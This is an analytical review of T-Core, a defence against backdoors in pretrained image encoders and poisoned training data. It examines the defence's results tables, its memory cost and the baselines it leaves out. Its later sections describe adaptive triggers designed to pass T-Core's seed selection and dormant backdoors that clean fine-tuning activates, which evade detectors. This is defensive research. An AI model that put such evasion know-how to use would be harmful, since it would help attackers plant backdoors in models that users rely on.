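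Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023) had used the same sequence in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*. Their defence, ASD, trains the whole network and starts from ten clean images per class. Choosing images class by class keeps a small trusted set balanced but becomes dangerous later. In the running example, the bird class has 5,000 clean and 1,250 poisoned images, so taking 90% of every class would include 5,625 images labelled "bird", at least 625 of them poisoned. T-Core ranks all the images together, so it can leave out much of the bird class.

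The loss-drop rule is for clean images that are hard to classify, such as a bird seen from behind. Their loss is high, like that of a poisoned truck image, so neither lowest-loss rule will pick them. Without the loss-drop rule, ASD reached only about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93% for the full method. The rule relies on the assumption that one epoch is enough for the temporary model to learn the trigger but not these hard images. The loss on poisoned images then falls quickly, so T-Core leaves them out.

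Anti-Backdoor Learning relies on this assumption, which Zhang and colleagues found unreliable when only the head trains. Conditions are somewhat better in the third stage, because some encoder channels also train and the trigger is more common among the remaining images. If no poison has entered the trusted set, poisoned images make up 4% of the remainder when the trusted set reaches 40% of the data, and 25% when only 5,000 images remain. Blended should still be a hard attack for this rule, since the head learned Blended's poisoned images more slowly than clean ones.

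Zhang and colleagues argue that a few mistakes would do little harm, because poisoned images that are hard to learn need much more data and training to take effect. ASD's results suggest that the number of mistakes can matter a great deal. When Gao and colleagues deliberately put three Blended images among their 100 clean seeds, the attack succeeded 0.8% of the time. With four, it succeeded 99.9% of the time, while BadNets and WaNet succeeded at most 5.4% of the time. T-Core starts with thousands of images, so four would be a much smaller share. But ASD revises its trusted set at every epoch and learns from suspect images without using their labels, whereas T-Core's trusted set only grows, and a poisoned image that enters it keeps its false label to the end.

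### FT-SAM and I-BAU with only the head trained

To test bootstrapped retraining separately, Zhang and colleagues used a clean CIFAR-10 encoder and poisoned the traffic-sign dataset with each of seven attacks. They gave every method truly clean images equal to 10%, 30% or 50% of the original dataset. FT-SAM and I-BAU used these images to repair the backdoored head, while T-Core used them as a starting trusted set and trained a head by growing that set. All three methods left the encoder unchanged.

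The table shows clean accuracy and attack success rate in per cent for Blended. Without a defence, the figures were 81.30 / 90.39.

| Clean images available | FT-SAM | I-BAU | T-Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22.24 / 4.50 | 17.36 / 0.74 | 78.47 / 4.15 |
| 30% | 24.70 / 10.87 | 17.82 / 0.75 | 80.24 / 1.04 |
| 50% | 27.58 / 10.70 | 15.60 / 0.48 | 80.95 / 0.13 |

The other attacks gave similar results. With 10% clean images, FT-SAM's accuracy was between 19% and 23% for all seven.

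Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to clean and backdoor features being tangled together in the head, so that removing one set harms the other. The WaNet results count against this explanation, because FT-SAM reduced accuracy from 81% to 19% even though there was hardly any backdoor to remove: the attack succeeded only 9% of the time without a defence.

Poor tuning is a more likely cause. FT-SAM is ordinary fine-tuning when the size $\rho$ of its weight shifts is zero. If a head is already 81% accurate, fine-tuning it on thousands of correctly labelled images from the same dataset should keep most of that accuracy. A small enough $\rho$ should therefore give an accuracy far above 22%, though it might leave more of the backdoor. I-BAU's accuracy was lower with 50% clean images than with 10%, which also suggests the optimisation was going wrong.

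FT-SAM and I-BAU both kept much higher accuracy when they could train the whole network. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023), which introduced FT-SAM, reports one test in which accuracy was 93.3% after FT-SAM and 90.7% after I-BAU. I-BAU's own paper, *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (2021), describes the method as effective with only 100 clean samples. In the RNP tests, run by a rival group, I-BAU kept an average accuracy of 88% on CIFAR-10 with 500 clean images, but attacks still succeeded 22% of the time. These results suggest that settings chosen for a full network may have been wrong for three layers on a frozen encoder, though they don't prove that either method would work on a head alone.

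Zhang and colleagues also leave out a much simpler baseline. Because the encoder and the subset are both clean in this test, the user could discard the backdoored head and train a new one on the subset alone. That classifier could not contain the attacker's backdoor. With 10% of the traffic-sign dataset, it would have about 3,900 training images, or roughly 90 per sign on average. It would probably be less accurate than T-Core's, but without a result for it, nobody can tell how much accuracy the extra rounds add.

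The extra rounds also reduce security. With 10% clean images, T-Core's accuracy was 78%, so errors spread evenly over the 43 signs would give an attack success rate of about 0.5%. The measured rates were 3% to 7%. Unless the classifier's mistakes happen to favour the target sign, some poisoned images entered the trusted set and took effect. A new head trained on the clean subset would avoid this.

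### How fast to grow and when to stop

Zhang and colleagues varied the two lowest-loss rules on CIFAR-10 and stopped each run at 90% of the dataset. The table shows clean accuracy and attack success rate for the Blended attack. Without a defense, clean accuracy was 84.84% and attack success rate was 89.12%.

| Added per round from each class | 2% overall | 5% overall | 7% overall | 10% overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
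| 1% | 88.6 / 4.5 | 87.4 / 4.9 | 88.0 / 6.4 | 86.9 / 13.8 |
| 2% | 88.1 / 4.4 | 87.4 / 5.9 | 87.1 / 7.4 | 86.3 / 16.1 |
| 5% | 86.6 / 8.5 | 85.3 / 12.7 | 83.2 / 26.1 | 82.6 / 44.2 |

Slower growth was better on both measures, and this was also true for SIG, whose success rate ranged from 2% to 41%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the per-class rule needs more caution than the overall rule. Gao and colleagues had also found that their early stage, which chooses images class by class, admits many poisoned images if the selection grows too quickly.

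The fast settings in the table also rely much more on low loss as a sign that an image is clean. At 2% and 2%, the lowest-loss rules stop when the trusted set is about 40% of the dataset, and the loss-drop rule selects the rest. At 5% and 10%, the lowest-loss rules continue to about 81%. Running more rounds at a slow rate would separate the effect of this reliance from the effect of speed.

A second set of tests varied the point at which the trusted set stops growing. Each pair of figures again shows clean accuracy and attack success rate, in per cent.

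| Stop at | SIG | Poisoned images admitted | Blended | Poisoned images admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 76.22 / 1.63 | 0 | 77.10 / 1.56 | 0 |
| 80% | 79.41 / 2.06 | 0 | 80.63 / 2.31 | 0 |
| 85% | 81.09 / 1.87 | 0 | 82.26 / 3.71 | 5 |
| 90% | 87.31 / 2.54 | 0 | 87.35 / 5.90 | 13 |
| 95% | 87.62 / 3.11 | 9 | 86.62 / 79.38 | 88 |
| 97% | 85.13 / 12.48 | 65 | 85.54 / 71.54 | 568 |

With Blended, stopping at 90% admits 13 poisoned images and leaves an attack success rate of 5.90%, while stopping at 95% admits 88 and raises the rate to 79.38%. The higher rate is hard to reconcile with the argument that stray poisoned images need much more data to become effective, since 88 images are less than 0.2% of a trusted set of 47,500.

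The backdoor returns while the loss-drop rule is still selecting clean images much better than chance. When the trusted set reaches 90% of the data, a quarter of the remaining 5,000 images are poisoned, but only about 3% of the next 2,500 that T-Core adds are. The rule stops working for Blended between 95% and 97%, where about 480 of the 1,000 added images are poisoned, roughly what random selection would give.

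The 90% row exactly matches the unrounded result for 2% per class and 5% overall in the growth-rate tests. The stopping-point tests so seem to have used 5% for the overall rule, although the paper's list of settings gives 2%. The slower setting did slightly better at the same stopping point, with an attack success rate of 4.43% for Blended.

Zhang and colleagues advise tuning the stopping point carefully for different kinds of dataset poisoning. A user who doesn't know whether the dataset is poisoned cannot do this, because measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger. Accuracy isn't a useful guide either, since it fell by less than one point between stopping points of 90% and 95% with Blended and rose slightly with SIG. Stopping at 85% would leave more room for error but lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 by five to six points.

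## Tests of the whole method, its accuracy and its cost

Zhang and colleagues ran T-Core's stages in sequence, as a user would, without using any knowledge of where the backdoor was, and stopped expanding the trusted set at 90% of the dataset. They tested 17 combinations of poisoned encoder and downstream task, first with clean data and then with the encoder's trigger in the data as well. Another 35 tests paired a clean encoder with seven dataset attacks on each of five datasets. In 119 more, one attacker poisoned the encoder and another independently poisoned the data with a different trigger. All these tests used a ResNet18 encoder, and each figure appears to come from a single run.

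### How much of the backdoor remained

After T-Core, no attack succeeded more than 6.5% of the time when only the encoder was poisoned. When the data also carried the same trigger, every attack's success rate was below 7%. Zhang and colleagues report rates below 10% when only the dataset was poisoned.

At least one test with two attackers is an exception, because some of the backdoor probably survived. With DRUPE in a CIFAR-10 encoder and BadNets in the STL-10 training images, T-Core cut the BadNets trigger's success rate from 75.22% to 10.92%. In other tests with this encoder and dataset, the classifier was about 64% accurate after T-Core. If its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the trigger would appear to work only about 4% of the time with no backdoor left.

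A limit of 10% is also lenient for a task with many classes. On GTSRB, which has 43 classes of traffic sign, T-Core reached 93.28% accuracy with a CIFAR-10 encoder poisoned with DRUPE. The defended model still classified 4.50% of triggered images as the target sign. That is far below the 98.10% without a defence, but evenly spread errors would produce only about 0.2%.

### Where accuracy rises and where it falls

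According to Zhang and colleagues, T-Core improves accuracy in most cases. Across encoder poisoning and same-trigger poisoning, it did so in 18 of 34 tests, all of them on traffic signs or house numbers. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy compared with no defence.

| User's task | Tests | Smallest change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 10 | +10.1 | +23.8 |
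| SVHN (house numbers) | 8 | +14.3 | +28.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | −6.8 | −18.7 |
| STL-10 | 6 | −4.1 | −21.4 |
| ImageNet subset | 4 | −1.0 | −10.5 |

Accuracy therefore improved on two datasets and fell on three, and the narrow majority depends on how many tests used each dataset. Tests with dataset poisoning gave similar results for two of these tasks. Accuracy on GTSRB was 91% to 94% after T-Core, compared with 79% to 82% for undefended classifiers in a similar test. Accuracy on the ImageNet subset fell by 1.4 to 6.1 points under all seven attacks.

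As with channel filtering on its own, the gains probably come from adapting the encoder to the new task. *TinyTL* (Cai, Gan and colleagues, 2020) measured a similar effect in networks without backdoors. It started from an encoder pretrained on ImageNet and compared training the head alone with training the head and the normalisation layers. Training the normalisation layers as well raised accuracy from 44.9% to 68.1% on aircraft models and from 50.9% to 77.9% on car models, but only from 91.3% to 92.2% on pet breeds. ImageNet contains many dog and cat breeds, so the pretrained features already suited the pets.

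Traffic signs and house numbers look little like the photographs in CIFAR-10 or STL-10, so an encoder trained on those photographs can improve a lot from retraining. A fairer baseline would let the undefended classifier retrain a tenth of its encoder too.

The losses need a different explanation. When Zhang and colleagues tested channel filtering separately, they retrained the reset channels and the head on data known to be clean. Comparing those results with those of the whole method shows where accuracy is lost. All figures are clean accuracy in per cent, with only the encoder poisoned.

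| Attack, pretraining data → user's task | No defence | Channel filtering and retraining | Whole method |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | 76.58 | 76.26 | 55.23 |
| DRUPE, CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | 71.85 | 72.06 | 54.54 |
| BadEncoder, STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | 70.57 | 66.59 | 60.65 |
| SSLBackdoor, ImageNet → ImageNet subset | 82.85 | 85.76 | 72.35 |
| CorruptEncoder, ImageNet → ImageNet subset | 82.35 | 84.53 | 72.82 |
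| BadEncoder, CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 65.35 | 92.20 | 85.93 |
| BadEncoder, CIFAR-10 → GTSRB | 80.77 | 90.07 | 90.86 |

Resetting a tenth of the channels barely lowered accuracy on STL-10, so the 21-point drop with BadEncoder must come mainly from choosing the images and growing the training set.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the 21-point loss of accuracy to the small size of STL-10. T-Core stops at 4,500 of the dataset's 5,000 training images, which they say leaves training incomplete. Losing 500 images at random would hardly lower accuracy that much, but a small dataset also means fewer updates per pass. At a batch size of 128, one pass over 4,500 images is 36 updates, compared with 352 for 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. If too few updates are the cause, training for longer on the final set should recover much of the accuracy, but the paper reports no such test.

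The choice of images might matter too. Five hundred images is exactly the size of one STL-10 class, and the last growth rule ranks all classes together, so T-Core could leave out most of a single class. Losing a class completely would lower overall accuracy by about eight points, starting from the undefended model's accuracy. Per-class accuracy would show whether this happens.

Some of the variation has no obvious explanation. With the same BadEncoder encoder, accuracy on STL-10 was 55.23% when the data were clean and 66.24% when the data carried the trigger. The classifier was more accurate with poisoned data in 14 of the 17 combinations. Poisoning the data should not improve accuracy, so the two sets of tests may have used different settings. In the two-attacker tests with the BadEncoder encoder on STL-10, accuracy ranged from 53% to 69% depending on the dataset attack.

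The encoder's source also matters. With a clean STL-10 encoder and data poisoned with WaNet, T-Core raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.40% to 87.58%. With BadEncoder's poisoned STL-10 encoder and clean data, it lowered accuracy from 70.57% to 60.65%. Without a defence, the second encoder was about 14 points less accurate than the first. The backdoor probably didn't cause this gap, since Jia and colleagues found that BadEncoder usually lowers accuracy by less than one point. But Zhang and colleagues trained the clean encoder themselves and downloaded the poisoned one, so the two may differ in training quality.

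### Vision transformers

T-Core also ran on a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and processes them through a series of identical blocks. Each row of a linear layer's weight matrix counts as a channel. If $w_k$ is row $k$, $b_k$ its bias and $x$ the layer's input, the masked output is

$$y_k = m_k\,(w_k\cdot x)+b_k.$$

The mask leaves the bias alone, so a channel with $m_k=0$ still outputs a constant, but a constant carries no information about a trigger.

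Unlearning changes the scales and shifts of the transformer's layer normalisation, which averages over the channels within one patch instead of over a batch of images. Layer normalisation therefore does not cancel the weakening of a single channel the way recomputed batch averages can in a ResNet18.

The table shows clean accuracy and attack success rate in per cent.

| Threat and attack | No defence | T-Core |
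|---|---|---|
| Dataset poisoning, BadNets | 72.17 / 87.57 | 70.94 / 4.35 |
| Dataset poisoning, Blended | 72.09 / 82.53 | 70.91 / 3.55 |
| Dataset poisoning, SIG | 72.03 / 62.99 | 70.94 / 3.15 |
| Encoder poisoning, BadEncoder | 60.33 / 98.79 | 56.46 / 0.26 |
| Encoder poisoning, DRUPE | 66.22 / 99.83 | 64.95 / 4.50 |
| Same-trigger poisoning, BadEncoder | 58.02 / 99.99 | 55.55 / 2.50 |
| Same-trigger poisoning, DRUPE | 66.20 / 99.99 | 65.25 / 5.57 |

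These figures follow the paper's column headings, because its caption swaps the numbers of the first two threats. The attack success rates are as low as with a ResNet18. Accuracy fell by about one to four points in all seven tests, with none of the large gains seen on GTSRB and SVHN. Zhang and colleagues do not name the dataset or the size of the transformer for these tests, so the task may explain the lack of gains better than the architecture does.

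### No rival for the whole task

The T-Core paper covers 14 other defences but runs none of them on the whole task. It compares T-Core's image selection with other image selection methods, its channel filtering with distillation, and its retraining with FT-SAM and I-BAU. Zhang and colleagues justify this by pointing out that no earlier defence was designed for a user who suspects both the encoder and the data.

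That description is fair for each defence alone, but a user could combine several. META-SIFT could select images, SSL-Distillation could use them to produce a new encoder, and the user could then train a new head on the same images. Zhang and colleagues had already adapted both methods to their setting, so comparing T-Core with this combination would have needed little new code. The tests they ran show that T-Core works much better than doing nothing, but not whether it works better than a sensible combination of older methods.

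One method, TSC, can serve as a rough comparison for encoder poisoning alone. It merges differently ordered copies of a model, and Peng and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 encoders with BadEncoder backdoors. The table shows their results beside T-Core's. The figures after each repair are clean accuracy and attack success rate in per cent.

| User's task | Accuracy before TSC | After TSC | Accuracy before T-Core | After T-Core |
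|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 76.7 | 71.1 / 4.4 | 76.6 | 55.2 / 4.3 |
| GTSRB | 81.1 | 77.6 / 1.7 | 80.8 | 90.9 / 3.9 |
| SVHN | 63.1 | 64.1 / 10.3 | 65.4 | 85.9 / 3.8 |

TSC kept 16 points more accuracy on STL-10, while T-Core did better on the other two tasks, where adapting the encoder helps. The comparison is rough because Peng and colleagues trained and poisoned their own encoders. TSC also used 5% of the clean pretraining images and updated every weight, which exceeds the budget T-Core assumes. Still, it would have given a useful upper reference point.

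Another missing baseline is fine-tuning the whole ResNet18 on the images T-Core selects. Whether a user has enough compute for that depends on how much T-Core uses.

### Running time

Zhang and colleagues measured the cost of each stage on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18 and a batch size of 128.

| Stage | Time (seconds) | Peak graphics memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| Topological invariance sifting | 294.4 | 5,312 |
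| Seed expansion | 60.1 | 3,338 |
| Channel filtering | 105.6 | 3,484 |
| Bootstrapped retraining | 642.2 | 4,794 |
| Whole method | 1,102.3 | 5,312 |

The whole method takes a little over 18 minutes, and retraining accounts for 58% of that time. The paper does not name the graphics card, so users with a slower device can't work out from these times how long the method would take them.

For comparison, *GARD* (2026) reports that four defences for models trained on both images and text took between 42.5 and 215 minutes on an RTX 4090, a fast consumer card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Those models are usually much larger than a ResNet18, and the defences used between 20,000 and 500,000 clean images or image–text pairs, so 18 minutes without clean data is reasonable but not directly comparable.

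A ResNet18 is so small that a user could probably also train one on CIFAR-10 from scratch in 18 minutes on a modern card. That would avoid the poisoned encoder and let the user apply the older defences for full training against dataset poisoning. The timing test therefore does not represent a user who has to keep the encoder. A useful test for that user would time T-Core on an encoder too large to retrain.

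Selecting the seeds takes over a quarter of the time, and that share may grow with larger datasets. The next table shows selection times in seconds for different numbers of images per class.

| Method | 100 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 0.3 | 3.1 | 7.0 | 14.1 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.7 | 6.0 | 14.8 | 29.5 |
| IBD-PSC | 3.8 | 26.8 | 64.8 | 139.7 |
| SPECTRE | 14.5 | 118.0 | 231.7 | 456.6 |
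| META-SIFT | 48.0 | 128.3 | 267.1 | 489.3 |
| T-Core | 7.0 | 46.7 | 129.3 | 294.4 |

T-Core was nearly seven times as fast as META-SIFT with 100 images per class, but only 1.7 times as fast with 5,000. Doubling the class size from 2,500 to 5,000 multiplied T-Core's time by 2.3 and META-SIFT's by 1.8. If both trends continued, META-SIFT would match T-Core's speed at about 25,000 images per class. T-Core's time probably grows faster because of its search for nearest neighbours, since comparing every image with every other takes four times as long when the number of images doubles.

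Spectral Signatures took 14 seconds and often chose clean seeds on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. It was less reliable than T-Core, but that might be acceptable when time is short.

### Why training fewer weights saves so little memory

Zhang and colleagues call T-Core memory-efficient because it updates only part of the encoder. They say its peak memory is below 5 gigabytes, but they measured 5,312 megabytes, which is slightly more. The larger problem with their argument is that the number of weights being trained is a poor guide to memory use.

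*MemFLoRA* (Akbulut, Geier and Schlichtmann, 2026) divides training memory into five parts: the weights, their gradients, the extra values the optimiser keeps for each trained weight, the activations (the layers' stored intermediate outputs) and temporary working space. Training fewer weights reduces the memory for gradients and optimiser values but may leave the memory for activations almost unchanged.

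The reason is visible in a single linear layer. Let $a$ be its input, written as a row for each image, and $aW+b$ its output. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, then, as Cai and colleagues explain,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}=GW^\top,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W}=a^\top G,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b}=G^\top\mathbf{1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones that adds up the images. Passing the gradient back to the previous layer needs only $W$, and training the bias $b$ needs only $G$. Training $W$ also needs $a$, so the program must keep the layer's input from the forward pass.

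Now suppose only channel $k$, the $k$th column of $W$, is trainable. Its gradient is $a^\top G_k$, which still depends on all of $a$. Retraining even one channel therefore requires storing the layer's entire input. T-Core retrains 10% of the channels in every layer, so it must store the same inputs as full fine-tuning.

Channel filtering needs a similar amount of memory. The gradient for a normalisation layer's scale depends on the values it multiplies, so training has to store those values. The same is true of the filtering mask, which is also a set of multipliers. Cai and colleagues calculated the training memory for a small phone network without a backdoor, using a batch of eight images. Training the head alone took 31 megabytes, training the head and normalisation layers took 192, and training everything took 391.

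IA3, a method for adapting language models, is even closer to T-Core's mask because it learns only multipliers for the activations. In a comparison in *Activation-Efficient Fine-Tuning via Sequence-Compressed Low-Rank Subspaces* (2026), it trained about 0.003% of the model's weights but used 32 gigabytes of memory, among the most of the methods compared.

Akbulut and colleagues found the same in small convolutional networks that recognise human activities from motion sensors. One version of LoRA trained 37,100 weights instead of 2.25 million. This cut the optimiser's memory from 18 megabytes to 0.3, but total memory fell only from 667 megabytes to 593, because activations took up 583 of those 593.

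A rough calculation for T-Core's own encoder gives a similar result. In a ResNet18 built for 32-pixel images, the convolutions output about 614,000 numbers per image. Training normally stores these and about as many again after normalisation and activation. At four bytes per number, that takes about 630 megabytes for a batch of 128 images. Training all 11 million weights would also take about 135 megabytes for their gradients and for an optimiser that keeps two values per weight. Retraining only a tenth of the weights saves about 120 of those 135 megabytes.

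That saving is small compared with the 4,794 megabytes that T-Core's retraining stage used. Most of that memory must be working space, data or other overhead, which training fewer weights does not remove. A graphics card that can run T-Core on a ResNet18 can therefore almost certainly fine-tune the whole network, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how much memory full fine-tuning uses.

The measurements also suggest that the code could use less memory. Seed expansion trains only a head, yet it used 3,338 megabytes, nearly as much as channel filtering, which sends gradients through the whole encoder. The peak of 5,312 megabytes occurs during seed selection, which needs no gradients for the encoder. The search for neighbours may cause this peak, because comparing one class of 5,000 images with all 50,000 produces 250 million distances, or one gigabyte, at each of the three points in the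 network. Comparing smaller groups of images in turn could avoid it.

### Larger encoders

Activation memory grows in proportion to the batch size, the number of patches or words in each input, the width of the layers and the number of layers, as *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) notes. ViT-Base, a common vision transformer with about 86 million weights, splits an image into 196 patches plus one summary position. It has 12 blocks with a width of 768. A single array of activations in every block comes to

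$$197\times768\times12\times4\text{ bytes}\approx 7.3\text{ MB per image}.$$

Training rows in every linear layer requires at least ten such arrays per block. At T-Core's batch size of 128, these arrays take up more than 9 gigabytes even without weights or working space, which is too much for an 8-gigabyte card.

Restricting training to a few weights would not change this. *Vision Transformer Finetuning Benefits from Non-Smooth Components* (2026) compares training one part of a transformer at a time. Gradients and optimiser values took 220 megabytes for the attention layers and 0.14 megabytes for a set of normalisation layers, but the rest of the memory use stayed the same. *Efficient PEFT Methods with Adaptive Checkpointing for Vision Models and VLMs* (2026) reports that even models with 20 to 30 million weights often run out of memory during fine-tuning on graphics cards with 2 to 8 gigabytes.

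A user can reduce activation memory by training on smaller batches or by using gradient checkpointing, which stores only some layers' outputs and recomputes the others during the backward pass. Both methods take more time. They also reduce memory use in full fine-tuning, so they don't give T-Core an advantage over defences that train the whole network.

T-Core saves substantial memory when the encoder is very large and the batch is small. ViT-Large has 307 million weights, and storing a gradient and two optimiser values for each takes about 3.7 gigabytes. Training a tenth of the weights reduces this to about 0.4 gigabytes, and the 3.3 gigabytes saved could determine whether training fits on an 8-gigabyte card.

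T-Core could save more memory by resetting channels only in the encoder's last few layers. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that the backward calculation needs to reach only as far as the earliest trainable part of a network. This version of T-Core would therefore not need to store activations in the earlier layers. However, it would also leave the channels in those layers untouched, and a backdoor may depend on them. The published tests do not examine this trade-off.

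Cai and colleagues also adapted an encoder with little memory, by keeping its original weights fixed and training the biases and some small added branches. Their method needed 37 megabytes, six more than training the head alone, and reached 75.4% accuracy on the aircraft task, compared with 44.9% for the head alone. They did not test it on backdoors. Because it leaves the original weights in place, as LoRA does, a poisoned encoder might keep its backdoor unless the new branches counteracted it.

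### Images and labels

With T-Core, the user doesn't have to find clean images, but every image in the dataset needs a label because the method selects images within classes. It also leaves out 10% of the dataset (5,000 images for CIFAR-10) even when nothing is poisoned.

Zhang and colleagues name scarce training data as a key limitation and give STL-10 as the example. This limitation matters because people with little data are among those who gain most from a pretrained encoder. Someone with 5,000 labelled photographs may lose 20 points of accuracy by applying T-Core to an encoder that might have no backdoor. The paper reports no test of T-Core with both a clean encoder and clean data, so it is unknown how much accuracy a user who was never attacked would lose.

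STL-10 also includes 100,000 unlabelled photographs. A user in that position could pretrain a small encoder on them or use them to distil the suspect encoder, but T-Core cannot use unlabelled images.

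## Tests by attackers who know the defence and after further training

T-Core's main tests used attackers who designed their triggers without knowing about T-Core, and Zhang and colleagues measured each attack success rate only once, on the finished classifier. Each rate applies to one trigger and one set of weights. A low rate therefore doesn't rule out a high one for another trigger, or for the same trigger after further training has changed the weights. An attacker can read the T-Core paper before choosing a trigger, and a user may fine-tune the classifier again whenever new photographs arrive.

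Older defences have already failed in the first way, since researchers designed Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch to beat defences that look for clusters of poison.

### A trigger designed to pass T-Core's selection

Every later step of T-Core depends on the seed set, so Zhang and colleagues built an attack on the step that chooses it, topological invariance sifting. They ran the sifting on clean data to see which images of the target class it selects, then designed a trigger to make images carrying it resemble the selected ones at several layers of the network. This attacker knows exactly how the sifting works and has both the encoder and the downstream dataset.

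The trigger is a pattern added to the whole image, with a limit on how much it can change any pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 255). The table shows the percentage clean accuracy and attack success rate on CIFAR-10.

| Largest pixel change | No defence | T-Core | Poisoned images in the seed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83.37 / 83.71 | 81.79 / 5.65 | 0 |
| 8 | 83.65 / 96.08 | 82.97 / 13.42 | 1 |
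| 12 | 83.41 / 96.51 | 81.67 / 21.49 | 4 |
| 16 | 84.04 / 96.75 | 81.42 / 92.52 | 38 |

At a limit of 16, the sifting was more likely to select poisoned images than clean ones. With the usual poison rate of 20%, T-Core picks 62 seeds from the target class, so 38 poisoned seeds would be 61% of them. The accuracy was almost the same as at a limit of 12, so the user would get no warning from it.

Zhang and colleagues call 16 a significant budget and conclude that T-Core resists moderate changes. A change of 16 is about 6% of the full range, which is large for an attacker who wants the pattern to be invisible. But someone who poisons a dataset doesn't always need an invisible pattern, and BadNets, for example, uses a visible patch. If the attacker also labels trucks as birds, as most of the dataset attacks do, a person checking the images would probably notice the wrong label before a faint pattern.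 This kind of attacker could easily use a change of 16, and the success rate is already above 10% at a limit of 8.

A more serious obstacle to the attack is that the attacker must know which encoder the user will choose. Someone who only slips images into a dataset would not normally know this. A dishonest supplier of both the encoder and the data would, but could also alter the encoder, which this test does not include.

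The test also lacks a control, because Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the trigger fools a classifier that has never seen a poisoned image. A pattern that gives any image the features of a bird might fool such a classifier too. This effect could account for part of the 13% and 21%, and choosing cleaner training images would not reduce that part. The jump to 92.52% more likely comes from a real backdoor, because it coincides with the failure of the seed selection.

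T-Core's accuracy of 81% to 83% is also hard to explain. In other CIFAR-10 tests with a similar undefended accuracy, T-Core reached 87% to 88% when it stopped at 90% of the dataset, and 81% to 82% when it stopped at 85%. If the adaptive test used the earlier stopping point, the default setting might have let in more poison.

These results come from one adaptive attack on one dataset. They prove that an informed attacker can defeat T-Core. The low rate at a limit of 4 is much weaker evidence in T-Core's favour, since it shows only that this attack failed, and a better one might succeed. The attack targets only the choice of seeds. Zhang and colleagues did not test backdoors designed to survive the channel filtering or to enter the training set as it grows.

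### Backdoors that clean fine-tuning activates

*Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024) describes backdoors that are dormant when the user receives the model, so even the correct trigger has no effect. They become active later without further action by the attacker. A security check at download finds nothing because there is no working backdoor yet.

*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of this kind on image encoders, in which the user activates the backdoor by fine-tuning the encoder on clean data. The backdoor survives even when the user trains every layer. Earlier attacks of this type mostly relied on the user freezing part of the encoder or choosing a task close to the original one. The success rate of Yao's latent backdoor, for example, fell from 99% to 0% when the user trained every layer.

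The attacker chooses a faint trigger that changes no pixel by more than 8 out of 255, and trains the encoder on the backdoor and a task like the user's at the same time. Before releasing the encoder, the attacker trains it to stop responding to the trigger. The attacker never touches the user's data or training, but has to guess the user's kind of task and obtain some images for it. In the main tests, the attacker's and the user's images came from the same dataset but did not overlap.

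Jin and colleagues tested most defences on a ResNet-50, a larger relative of the ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet. The user's task was to classify the aerial and satellite pictures in RESISC into 45 classes, and the target class was "parking lot". Averaged over five runs, the attack success rate was 0.01% before the user's fine-tuning and 87.05% afterwards, with a clean accuracy of 92.87%.

The 0.01% is not strong evidence that the backdoor is well hidden, because the classifier could barely classify RESISC images before fine-tuning. Its accuracy was 2.09%, about the same as guessing among 45 classes, so it had not learned to recognise parking lots, which the trigger depends on. Two detectors provide better evidence. DECREE, which tries to reconstruct a trigger from an encoder's features, flagged none of the five released encoders or the five fine-tuned ones. Neural Cleanse, which tries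 to reconstruct a trigger for every class, flagged one fine-tuned classifier, but the true target was not among the five classes it ranked most suspicious.

Jin and colleagues usually count all test images in the attack success rate, including those that already belong to the target class. This makes little difference with 45 classes but can be very misleading with two. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images with or without tumours, Yao's latent backdoor scored 57.0% by this count, but only 1.9% of the images from the other class switched to the target class when the trigger appeared. For Poison-then-Hide, the two figures were 91.9% and 71.8%, so that attack still works by the stricter measure, though less often.

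### How the defences did

The next table shows attack success rates on RESISC, in per cent. Jin and colleagues applied some defences before the user's fine-tuning and others after it, then fine-tuned the resulting models on clean data.

| Defence | Applied | After the defence | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.01 | 87.05 |
| Fine-Pruning | Before the user's fine-tuning | 0.16 | 60.46 |
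| Fine-Pruning | After it | 20.13 | 47.63 |
| MIMIC, clean reference | Before | 0.33 | 19.93 |
| MIMIC, pruned reference | Before | 3.80 | 47.49 |
| MIMIC, clean reference | After | 0.33 | 6.70 |
| MIMIC, pruned reference | After | 2.89 | 25.06 |
| MARTINI | After | 99.85 | 81.50 |
| CLIP-Inspector, on CLIP | After | 2.15 | Not reported |

Fine-Pruning deletes channels that are inactive on clean images. When Jin and colleagues applied it to the fine-tuned classifier, the backdoor's success rate fell to 20%, but accuracy also fell from 93% to 62%. Most users would respond to such a loss by fine-tuning again, which restored the accuracy but also much of the backdoor.

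MIMIC's results depend heavily on the reference encoder, which guides the repair by distillation. The largest rebound, to 47%, occurred with a reference made by pruning, presumably from the suspect encoder, so the reference may have carried part of the backdoor. The average is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 25 points either way. With a clean reference, the attack's success rate returned to 7% or 20%. But, as with the filters that rely on DINOv2, a user who has such a reference could often use it instead of the suspect encoder.

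The MIMIC test also seems to differ from the published method, in which Han and colleagues train a new encoder from random weights. Jin and colleagues appear to start from the suspect encoder instead and train it to match the reference. Starting from the suspect weights makes it easier for a dormant backdoor to remain.

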